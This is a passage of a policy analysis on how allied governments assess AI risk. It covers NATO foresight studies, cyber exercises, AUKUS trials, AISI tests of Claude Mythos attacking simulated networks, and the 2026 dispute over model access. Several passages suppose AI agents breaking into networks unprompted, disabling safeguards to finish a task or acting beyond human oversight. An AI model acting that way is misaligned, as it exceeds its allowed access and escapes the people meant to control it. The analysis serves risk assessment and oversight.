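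The range of countries that must agree on a text also affects which dangers it mentions. Consensus drafting seems to keep accidents out of some texts and bring them into others. A text meant for both the United States and China can't name either as the threat, but both can accept that machines fail and that humans should stay in charge. This may be why the first REAIM text, in 2023, mentioned unintended consequences, while the Five Country ministers have barely mentioned them.

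The US-China channel goes further than the norms because it is meant for reporting specific events. Experts told VOA that an alert might follow if an autonomous agent entered another country's networks without permission, or if an accidental cyberattack shut down a hospital. The main Five Eyes and NATO texts of 2026 contain no comparable promise to report AI incidents, although allies have older channels for urgent news.

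If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network while working on an unrelated task, Washington could help the hospital by telling Beijing which network the agent had entered, when it began and how to block it, without sharing any wider assessment of the model. Washington would also want Beijing to believe that nobody had ordered the attack, but a government that had ordered it would deny it too. Sharing the agent's logs might settle whether anyone had ordered the attack, but it could also show Chinese intelligence how the agent got in.

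## Foresight studies and expert forecasts

Defence planners also try to identify dangers from AI before anything has gone wrong. NATO does much of this through its research body, the Science and Technology Organization. NATO's Chief Scientist, the alliance's top scientific adviser, runs the organisation's Brussels office and chairs the board that sets its priorities, according to an interview published by the NATO Defense College, *NATO's Chief Scientist* (2025).

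### How a foresight study reaches a judgement

Many foresight studies begin with horizon scanning, a wide search for early signs of change. Guarguaglini reports in *NATO Launches Strategic AI Initiative for Horizon scanning* that NATO's Science and Technology Organization and communications agency started a horizon scan on the military implications of AI with a workshop in The Hague. Someone has to choose the subject before the search starts, so a team looking for military uses of AI will collect papers on drones and targeting but may miss those about models that resist shutdown.

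The team then asks specialists what the signs mean, by questionnaire or interview, a step called expert elicitation. The result can depend heavily on who is invited. Suppose the organisers ask nine experts how likely it is that an AI model will black out a power grid within ten years without anyone ordering it to. Five weapons specialists each say 1%, and four AI researchers each say 10%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%. If the organisers replace one weapons specialist with another AI researcher who says 10%, the median rises to 10%, although the other eight answers are the same. The average rises only from 5% to 6%.

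The answers also depend on how the question is worded. If the organisers had asked about hostile states blacking out the grid, none of the nine answers would have covered the accident. When the NATO Defense College asked the Chief Scientist which technology would matter most for the future of warfare, the Chief Scientist named AI and biotechnology, and said that AI would speed up decisions, help with electronic warfare and intelligence analysis, and control autonomous systems. The answer doesn't mention AI failing, but the interviewer hadn't asked about that.

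Some studies add a scenario workshop, in which participants suppose that an event has happened and discuss what would follow. They can learn a lot about the event's consequences, but not how likely it was.

### NATO's twenty-year trends

The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* is written mainly for senior leaders. It describes six trends:

1. Competition between states is spreading into areas such as space and cyber.
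2. States are racing for superiority in AI and quantum technology.
3. Synthetic biology is driving a revolution in biotechnology.
4. The divide between countries with and without critical resources is widening.
5. Public trust in science and government is fragmenting.
6. Armed forces and societies are becoming more dependent on technology.

The team surveyed the organisation's network of experts, scanned its research programmes and held two workshops in 2024. Staff also searched national strategies and think-tank reports, partly with AI tools. National strategies show what governments already think is important, and those governments may read the trends report before writing their next strategies. A government could then mistake its own idea for outside confirmation, much as happened with repeated reports in the Iraq case.

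The experts rated each trend's impact on NATO from 0 to 10 and estimated when it would reach full maturity. These ratings are close to a poll of defence specialists, but they are of little use for judging AI risk, because a high score could mean a great benefit or a great danger. AI is also grouped with quantum technology in one trend, so the ratings don't show what the experts thought of AI alone.

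The authors worried most about people misusing AI. They expected it to spread disinformation and to give criminals and terrorists tools that only powerful states once had. They also warned that an enemy could feed a model false data to manipulate its decisions. They came closest to discussing accidents when they wrote that relying too heavily on AI for decisions could have "major unintended implications for battlefield escalation".

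The public volume has one sentence on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work. It states that if anyone develops such AI, the effects on research will be "even more revolutionary" than those of generative AI. The volume does not discuss loss of control. Its statement that chatbots "are able to trick existing safeguards" and produce dangerous information is about misuse, since the news article it cites describes a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a chatbot to get past its safeguards.

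The chapter on biotechnology treated unintended harm more fully. It warned of accidents caused by inaccurate data, and proposed global biosafety standards and safeguards in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. There was no similar proposal for companies that develop frontier AI. The American threat assessment of 2026 had the same imbalance. The reason in both cases may be that biologists have a long record of laboratory accidents to draw on.

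The trends report has a second, classified volume, which may contain more on AI. But that volume's stated purpose is to recommend technology for future warfighting, so it is not an obvious place for a study of AI models that escape human control.

### Attacks on military AI

In March 2026 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a foresight study produced with the Office of the Chief Scientist. The study examines how adversaries might counter allied AI and what NATO should do about it. The team used horizon scanning, expert interviews, scenario modelling and a closed workshop in Washington. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, so participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it.

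The study's best-known conclusion is that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. An enemy could steal a model, poison its training data, jam the sensors that feed it or damage the data centre that runs it. Attackers already do similar things to ordinary computer systems, but interference does more damage when an army relies on AI to see and decide.

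This conclusion is reasonable for hostile attacks, and it is useful to commanders because it implies that good cyber security and backup power will still help. But it depends heavily on the study's question, which was how enemies attack AI. If an AI agent disables a safeguard because doing so helps with its task, no enemy is involved, so such a study would not naturally count the behaviour as a vulnerability. The Five Eyes guide to AI agents, published two months later, did cover such behaviour.

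The study's treatment of accidents may be more useful to allied forums than its main conclusion. The study predicted that complex AI systems would have normal accidents, which no enemy causes, and that these would be hard to tell apart from foreign interference. If an AI tool controlling a Baltic country's air defences started to ignore real aircraft, officers might suspect Russian tampering when the tool had failed, or dismiss real tampering as a fault. A forum that considers only threats would be prone to the first mistake.

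Workshop participants also ranked possible responses to a large attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and regarded a nuclear blast designed to disable electronics as highly escalatory and politically unacceptable over NATO territory. The Atlantic Council concluded from this that the target, damage and casualties matter more for escalation than whether a weapon uses AI. However, the participants ranked the options without the pressure of a real crisis, and the Atlantic Council warned that AI could leave real commanders less time to think.

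The team then described three futures. In the first, disciplined cyber security keeps the risks manageable. In the second, which the team thought less likely but more dangerous, states come to see nuclear weapons as an ordinary means of disabling enemy AI. In the third, allied leaders overestimate AI's early benefits, neglect its long-term risks and race for advantages that don't exist. Few public NATO-linked texts on AI treat the allies' own enthusiasm as a danger in itself.

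### Conversations in Riga, Cambridge and Oxford

NATO's centre of excellence for strategic communications, in Riga, took a much looser approach, bringing together academics, policy-makers and business people for four meetings in 2025. *The NextGen Information Environment* (Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili, 2026) summarises the results. Nobody prepared papers, the conversation was unscripted, and the report attributes no remark to a named speaker. The organisers used the first meeting to find out which subjects participants raised most often, then prioritised some of them at later meetings.

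The participants therefore chose the questions as well as answering them. The report names 43 people, including the two authors. Most were not weapons specialists. They included Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, and Anders Sandberg, who has worked on similar subjects. Their presence may help explain why the Riga report comes closer to discussing loss of control than the other two studies do, though this is a guess because the report doesn't attribute remarks to individuals.

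The authors expected that in about ten years AI agents would run parts of information campaigns "beyond direct human oversight", and that machines would try to influence other machines. They wrote that machines that make decisions without human involvement pose an "unprecedented threat to society". They urged governments to plan for catastrophes as well as gradual disruption. Most of their examples of catastrophe involve an enemy, such as one who poisons open-source models, but AI-driven trading and logistics could also be disrupted by accident. Elsewhere they proposed agreeing in advance what neighbouring countries should do if a military drone malfunctions or crosses a border.

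The evidence for these claims is thin. For instance, the report states that technology for predicting human consciousness already exists, but cites no experiment. The report is useful as a record of what well-informed people were worried about in 2025, but it gives little basis for judging how likely any of it is.

### Seventeen ways to keep control

*Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, from a technical group within the NATO Science and Technology Organization, is a study of how to design and manage systems rather than a forecast. It addresses the problem without assuming an adversary. The organisation released the report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

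Most governments agree that people should keep "meaningful human control" over military AI, but disagree about what that requires. The group separated the questions of when people exercise control, who exercises it, and whether they act on the system directly. An operator who approves each strike by a drone has direct control at the time of the strike. A commander who restricts the drone to a certain area before take-off sets limits in advance, and may not be monitoring it when it fires.

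The group identified 17 possible methods, including design guidelines, measures of how well operators understand a situation, and training for whole organisations. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* says the group found no universal solution and wanted people with different roles to take part from the early stages of design. In the group's view, control demands more than fitting an off switch, because organisations must maintain it throughout a system's life.

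The report's scope includes generative AI, but the group probably started work before ChatGPT appeared. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a NATO conference paper, suggests that the work lasted about four years. Like NATO's six principles, the group's methods suit systems that armed forces design or buy rather than models that private companies run.

### Starting from what AI can do

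The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, first covers what general-purpose AI can do, then what could go wrong. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated experts for the previous edition (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*).

The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, which covers cases where nobody intends harm. The experts judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working on their own. They also recorded disagreement about how likely it was. A NATO text could use similar wording without requiring the 32 member governments to agree on a probability.

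Negele and colleagues, writing for the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, examined when artificial general intelligence might arrive. They defined it as AI that matches or exceeds people at "most economically useful cognitive work". They reviewed about 300 sources. They took a range of dates from expert surveys and forecasting models, and used data on computing power, training data and algorithms to check whether anything was likely to halt progress before then. They concluded that such AI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, with substantial uncertainty.

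The Atlantic Council used data, algorithms and computing power to work out where an enemy could attack, while Negele and colleagues used the same three components to ask how capable AI might become. They also considered whether power could shift to AI systems themselves, which someone studying only the weak points of military software would have little reason to ask. They argued that the early arrival of advanced AI is plausible and important enough for European governments to plan for, though they did not claim to predict a date.

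The review's core sources were limited to English. Collection ended in November 2025, so the review's account of what AI still did badly quickly became outdated.

| Study | Time horizon | Main risks | Accidents or loss of control | How it states uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO Science and Technology Organization, trends | 2025–2045 | Rivalry, disinformation, dependence on companies | Over-reliance on AI; loss of control absent from the public volume | Phrases such as "highly likely"; expert ratings |
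| Atlantic Council | About ten years | Attacks on military AI, escalation | Normal accidents and human error | Three scenarios, one rated less likely |
| Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili | About ten years | Manipulation, data poisoning, loss of trust | AI agents beyond direct human oversight | Denies any certainty; no probabilities |
| NATO Science and Technology Organization, human control | A system's whole life | Weak human oversight of military AI | Main subject, for military systems | Says that no single method works everywhere |
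| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Present systems and the next few years | Misuse, malfunctions, effects on society | Both covered as malfunctions | Records disagreement among experts |
| Negele and colleagues | 2030–2040, possibly earlier | Shifts in economic and military power | Possible shift of power to AI systems | A range of dates, with reasons for doubt |

Allied governments helped choose experts for the International AI Safety Report, so they had access to an assessment that covered loss of control alongside misuse. The gap in NATO's trends report is probably due more to whom the team consulted and what it asked them than to a lack of material.

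### How well experts have forecast AI

Officials have already revised their expectations sharply. Negele and colleagues quote Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who said in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that she now expected it in 2026. Nobody can properly score that forecast because she didn't say what would count as approaching human reasoning.

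The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a clearer test of forecasts in a 2022 tournament. It asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier questions, to predict how AI would perform on specific tasks, including winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

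A single surprise proves little, since an event with an 8.6% chance should happen about once in twelve tries. But AI also did better than most forecasters expected on three other tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the experts had given the four actual outcomes a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The four results aren't independent, because one burst of progress could have improved them all, but both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

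The experts outperformed the superforecasters, whose general forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about AI. This is a modest argument for putting AI specialists on NATO's panels.

These results are about test scores, however, and a forecaster can underestimate a model's score while overestimating the harm it will do. Negele and colleagues describe a model that excelled at difficult mathematics exams but failed in peculiar ways when asked to sell T-shirts online. The tournament shows that defence planners should expect AI's abilities to arrive sooner than a typical expert forecast suggests, but not that accidents or attacks will come sooner by the same amount.

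### What a twenty-year report can offer

NATO's scientists published their two most recent trends reports in 2023 and 2025. In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. If they are right, a minister who relies on the trends report to learn what AI can do will usually have outdated information.

The NATO Science and Technology Organization uses long-range forecasts to help leaders understand how today's decisions limit tomorrow's choices, so that the alliance is "less strategically surprised". A warship that an ally orders this year may still be at sea in 2045, and its designers need to know that it will have to exchange data with 31 other armed forces. The supply of energy, rare materials and trained staff also changes slowly enough for a long-range forecast to help.

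Long-term trends can also correct overreactions to the latest product. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many commentators were disappointed, and some declared that AI progress was stalling. Negele and colleagues cite research that found the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 comparable to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The more recent jump was harder to see because there had been several releases in between.

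The trends report predicted that allies would become more dependent on private companies for critical defence needs, and raised the possibility that those companies would exploit this dependence. Allies did lose access to important AI models in June 2026, but on the orders of the American government. The report was right about the dependence but did not predict that a government would be the first to use it.

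A twenty-year forecast can do little more than that, and officials can't use it to decide when to act. For that, governments need early signs that they can check often. The Riga project aimed to find some, but the report from Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili offers themes and advice instead of a list of signs. A usable sign would be specific, such as a new model breaking into a realistic copy of a power grid's controls without human help. Britain's AI Security Institute could test each new model for this, and NATO's planners could agree beforehand how they would respond if one succeeded.

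## Exercises, joint trials and model tests

Exercises and tests are the closest officials come to an experiment, because they can watch what people and machines do instead of collecting opinions about what might happen, as a foresight study does. In 2026 allied governments talked through hypothetical AI crises, ran large cyber drills, tried out AI on military equipment and tested frontier models.

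### How a tabletop exercise works

Organisers write a scenario and give each player a role, such as interior minister or head of the national power company. A facilitator describes the opening events and asks the players what they would do. The facilitator later adds "injects", new pieces of information such as a false news report or a call from an allied government. Afterwards the players discuss what went wrong, and the organisers write up the lessons.

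Exercises are a good way to find gaps in procedure. Suppose British officials play out a blackout that a grid operator's AI model causes by mistake. The energy ministry assumes that the cyber security centre will warn Canada, where another operator uses the same model. The cyber security centre leaves the warning to the foreign ministry because nobody has attacked anything. If Canadian officials hear nothing for two hours, the organisers have found a real fault, which a short written rule might fix.

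The officials still know nothing new about how likely the blackout is, because the organisers decided that it would happen. The overall risk depends on two numbers:

Chance of serious harm = chance of the event × chance of serious harm if it happens

An exercise helps estimate how well a country would handle a crisis, but not how likely the crisis is. If the players fail to contain a simulated blackout in four sessions out of five, the country is probably ill-prepared, but the chance of such a blackout this decade could still be one in ten or one in ten thousand. Playing can even distort estimates of that chance, because people tend to rate an event as more likely once they have imagined it in detail.

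In August, the Five Country ministers compared lessons from their national AI tabletop exercises, but they did not give the scenarios, dates or lessons. In the text from the Australian Department of Home Affairs, they described the exercises as "respective", which suggests that several governments had held their own. If so, the governments may have rehearsed for quite different dangers.

The exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France opened with criminals having exploited a model, so the players knew from the start who was responsible. An exercise on loss of control would have to leave the cause open, because officials in a real case would at first see only a break-in and might spend a day looking for a hostile state. The ministers could have disclosed how each exercise opened without helping an attacker, and outsiders would then know whether any of the five governments had practised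 for a crisis with no human attacker.

### A narrow win at Bydgoszcz

FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes a three-day NATO exercise held in June at Bydgoszcz in Poland. Teams had to protect an invented state called Perantsa from Ukrainian specialists playing the attacking state, Karti. The attackers caused power cuts, flooding and a banking failure, and spread AI-generated posts to turn people against their government. One post read, "Perantsa can't help, but Karti does".

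The NATO teams successfully defended critical systems in two of the three scenarios. Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rotter, who directs the German armed forces' digitalisation centre, thought the Ukrainians were more creative, faster and better with AI. She also said that government ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Some participants joined from their home countries, and the teams had trouble coordinating across time zones.

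Rotter's remark about ministries is probably the most useful finding, because exercises can expose poor coordination. The score is less informative, since the organisers could have changed it by making the scenarios easier or harder. The think tank's brief describes AI only as a tool the two sides used, and no AI system in the story acts without direction.

### Crossed Swords and Cyber Coalition

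NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn runs Crossed Swords, an annual exercise that covers offensive as well as defensive operations. The 2026 edition ran from 2 to 6 November and drew more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026).

In a new training stream at NATO's Crossed Swords exercise, participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, citing a company statement, reported that they used OpenAI's Daybreak tools. *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) described this as training in offensive operations. OpenAI stressed human oversight, but the newspaper's report includes no results, such as how often an agent completed its task or how often a person had to stop an agent. Since OpenAI supplied the tools, figures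 from the organisers would be more convincing than figures from the company.

The 2025 edition had already included experiments with AI, according to Dall and Hladky's *Exercise Crossed Swords* (2025), a set of slides by the exercise's directors. In DVIDS's *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (2026), a US military news report, an American officer who took part said that "tactical AI‑assisted execution" had helped make the drill feel like a real operation. His remark doesn't show how often the AI made mistakes. Mistakes by AI agents will probably be harder to catch, because an agent can take many steps before anyone checks what it has done.

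Cyber Coalition is much larger, with teams from 29 allies and five partner countries, including Ireland and Ukraine, in its 2026 edition. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guerre hybride* (2026) dates the exercise from 27 November to 4 December and gives more than 2,000 participants, while The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) gives about 1,800. UNN's figure of about 1,300 is probably out of date, because NATO Allied Command Transformation had published the same figure for 2025.

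In earlier years the teams protected an imaginary ally, but in 2026 each team defended a digital version of its own country against ransomware, data theft and interference with satellites. Another scenario involved malware in a system for stopping drones. Ireland entered two teams, which included soldiers, health service staff and 18 people from the electricity company ESB. One of the Irish teams lost its virtual power grid for 10 or 15 minutes, and the other kept its grid running throughout.

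"At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise," Alan Sewell, a lead planner, told the Irish Times, which reported that security and ethical issues had made the planners hesitate. In the same week, NATO's senior cyber official warned about how much AI could speed up attacks. The Irish teams did well, but against people who weren't using AI to work faster.

American and Israeli forces have gone further. UA.News' *Israel and US hold first AI-focused CyberDome exercise* reports that more than 100 of their specialists trained in an exercise that used AI in both the defensive tools and the simulated attacks. Two close partners can agree on safeguards for such an exercise more easily than 34 countries can.

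| Exercise in 2026 | Participants | Role of AI | Findings made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bydgoszcz, June | NATO teams against Ukrainian specialists | Attackers spread AI-generated propaganda | Ministries coordinated poorly; Ukrainians worked faster |
| Crossed Swords, November | More than 250 people from over 40 countries | Participants built and ran AI agents | No results for the agents in OpenAI's account |
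| Cyber Coalition, November–December | 29 allies and five partners | None within the exercise | Remarks by individual teams |

Commander Tony Santos, who directed Cyber Coalition, said the aim was to test procedures and find gaps. The press reports appeared as the exercise ended, too early for a full list of gaps, but one from 2025 is known. A military lawyer quoted by natoaktual.cz, a Czech site that summarised a Guardian report, was working out whether countries could agree in advance on how to act when a cyber attack crosses borders, so that they wouldn't have to improvise. An AI agent that strayed from one ally's network into another's would raise the same question, possibly with no attacker to blame.

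NATO also uses AI to prepare exercises, which is separate from rehearsing AI's dangers. Magnuson (2026) reported in *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation* that the alliance had recently used AI to help organise a major exercise for the first time, on a small scale. NATO Allied Command Transformation has a project to help staff design and run scenarios with AI. A model that works from old scenarios will probably suggest familiar enemies, so staff who want a crisis with no enemy may have to specify that.

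Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber, wants exercises to cover more than attacks. At a conference in November, he called for realistic practice of "prioritisation, information-sharing, surge support and continuity", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026). He also wanted NATO to be able to withstand disruption to its AI tools. Organisers could test this by cutting off a team's AI halfway through an exercise, much as the American order in June cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models.

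### AUKUS trials of AI and autonomy

AUKUS partners test equipment more than decision-making. The foreign and defence ministers' *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations (AUKMIN)* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026) describes two recent trials. In one, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft carried, for the first time, AI algorithms designed by the AUKUS partners. The algorithms process data from sonobuoys, floating sensors that an aircraft drops into the sea to listen for submarines. In the other, at the REPMUS exercise, the partners tested ways to command a range of uncrewed systems.

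The ministers reported that the algorithms made processing faster. They did not mention errors or failures, but a diplomatic statement would be unlikely to do so. A crew also needs accurate results. If the software sorts 10,000 sound recordings, two of which contain a submarine, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the crew gets about 100 false alarms and at most two real ones. It would have to check them all, and might stop taking them seriously after the first fifty.

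The partners have a good reason to keep some of these figures secret, since knowing how often the software misses a submarine would help an enemy. They could still reveal whether anyone had stopped a trial or changed a design because a system behaved unexpectedly. More trials are likely, because the three countries have agreed a joint project on payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles and want the first equipment in 2027.

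### Mythos on a simulated network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more detail about its tests than most exercise organisers have about theirs. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The full attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish them.

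According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos completed every step in three of its ten runs, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished in six of ten runs. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's report that this version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten runs. Cooling Tower involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The April version had failed this simulation, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the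 institute did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

The test conditions favoured the model. Testers gave it access to the network and told it to attack. The network had no defenders or defensive tools, and testers did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

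Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. One of their arguments, reported in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch did not cause a catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of harm. It doesn't show that the abilities are harmless, because safeguards, alert defenders or a lack of interested attackers could also explain why no catastrophe followed.

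An intelligence analyst can use the test to judge capability, which is half of a threat assessment. Because the testers ordered the attack, the result doesn't establish intent, the other half, and has little bearing on loss of control. To learn whether a model would break into a network unprompted, they would have to give it an ordinary task that a break-in would make easier and see whether it broke in.

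### What ten runs can support

The newer version finished twice as often, but ten runs are few, and a model that truly succeeds 45% of the time would sometimes finish three and sometimes six. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard calculation, gives the range of true success rates that fit each result reasonably well:

3 of 10 runs: 30%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 65%

6 of 10 runs: 60%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 88%

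Ten runs would produce three or more successes only about one time in 40 if the true success rate were 7%, and three or fewer about as rarely if it were 65%.

The intervals overlap between 26% and 65%, but overlap doesn't by itself rule out a real difference. Together, the two versions succeeded in nine of 20 runs, split six to three. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, and its success on Cooling Tower also suggests this, but the runs on The Last Ones can't establish it.

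Testers would need roughly 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%. That would be expensive, because each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Ten runs do support the simpler claim that the model can carry out the whole attack. This may matter more to a defender than the exact success rate, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A real attacker might do worse, since a failed attempt could alert the defenders.

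Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 31%. An ally who hears that a model "could not complete" a test should ask how many runs the test included.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold rise each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was unclear whether they had started a new trend or made a single jump.

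### Several institutes, one model

The international network of institutes ran its first joint test in time for its San Francisco meeting in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean specialists led the work on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, whether it invented facts when it should have kept to a supplied text, and how well it worked in several languages. Small differences in method affected the results. In 2025 the network tested AI agents on tasks involving cyber security, fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

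The British results show how such differences can arise. Mythos kept making progress as the institute allowed it more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million. If a second institute had stopped each run at 10 million, it would probably have reported a weaker model, and both reports would have been accurate. Governments that receive only the conclusions might think the testers disagree about the danger.

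Joint tests can make results easier to compare by fixing the settings in advance. But if every institute uses a simulated network with no defenders, they may all overestimate what the model could do to a well-defended network. Some separately designed tests would help reduce that risk, though their results would be harder to compare.

### Who hears about the results

The UK institute published its main results on its website, so any government could read them at the same time as the press. It also works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the two have written advice for defenders together. The centre's head signed the Five Eyes warning in June, so British test results could have reached the other four countries' cyber agencies quickly through the centre. However, the signatories cited no tests, and it isn't public whether close partners received more detail than the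 institute published.

There is less evidence on defence ministries. In their June statement, the Australian and British ministers promised closer cooperation on AI safety science, emerging risks and testing methods, partly through a recently signed bilateral memorandum. Both defence ministers took part in that meeting, so they at least endorsed the idea. But the Australian Department of Defence text puts this promise under growth and economic resilience, while it puts the AI on the patrol aircraft under defence. The statement does not specify which officials will receive test results, or whether they must pass any to the armed forces.

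A test result may not change what decision-makers do, even when it reaches them. By mid-May a model had completed a simulated attack on industrial controls without human help. This was close to the kind of early sign that NATO's planners could have agreed to watch for. When NATO's leaders met in Ankara less than two months later, they mentioned powerful AI models only as something to adopt.

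## The 2026 dispute over allied access to Mythos and Fable

Britain's AI Security Institute could test Mythos in April because Anthropic, the developer, had given it access. Most European governments had no access and spent the spring asking for it. In June the US government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a ban that lasted 18 days.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyber attacks. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, so only vetted organisations could use it.

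| Date in 2026 | Event | What allies could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected partners | Britain tests it; Germany cannot |
| About 1 June | Anthropic offers access to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency | Nothing new, because the terms are still open |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI; Anthropic invites about 150 more organisations | Mythos Preview, for some organisations in more than 15 countries |
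| 12 June | The US Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both for everyone | Neither of the two models |
| Mid-June | Britain asks for an exemption; experts publish an open letter; AI executives meet G7 leaders | Neither |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 | Neither, as far as is known |
| 30 June–1 July | The Commerce Department lifts the controls; Fable 5 returns | Fable 5 |
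| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to approved partners | Reportedly no test for Britain before release |
| About 10 September | ENISA starts testing Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 for ENISA, but not version 5.1 |

### A restricted release

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, the company warned that such abilities might soon spread to people who were not committed to using them safely.

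The programme began with twelve American technology companies and about 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Of the eight European cyber security agencies that Politico asked about the model, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how Mythos worked but had not been able to test it. A spokesperson for the Dutch agency said the real impact of the flaws was difficult to verify without technical details. European authorities apparently had to rely on the press and conversations with American colleagues, according to heise online's *Anthropic*.

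Britain's head start probably owed a lot to its testers. The Decoder reports that the British institute had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had already tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to fill key posts, partly because its rigid pay scales put off people from the private sector. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* described the British institute as the only body outside the United States with access. If that is right, Australia, Canada and New Zealand had no more access than Germany, so belonging to Five Eyes was not enough to get the model.

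European institutions wanted access because Europeans also use the software in which Glasswing partners were finding flaws. By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, argued that all relevant institutions should have the model so that a few American companies did not gain an unfair advantage, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank also pressed for access, and 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the European Commission about the issue in May.

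Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May, and Anthropic offered ENISA access a few days later. Some later accounts call this an agreement, but an ENISA spokesperson said at the time, "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed." The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* suggested the two sides were probably still discussing who would hold the data, which systems ENISA could test and whether it could share its findings with member states. A rule against sharing would have worked much like originator control, with a company as the originator.

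The US government already had some influence over who got the model. According to TeckNexus, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had opposed an earlier plan to give about 70 more organisations access, and Anthropic had reportedly told the Commission to seek American permission. No official document supports either claim.

### The executive order of 2 June

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide, through a classified process, which models have strong enough cyber abilities to be "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for these models. Developers who joined would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would choose those partners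 with officials.

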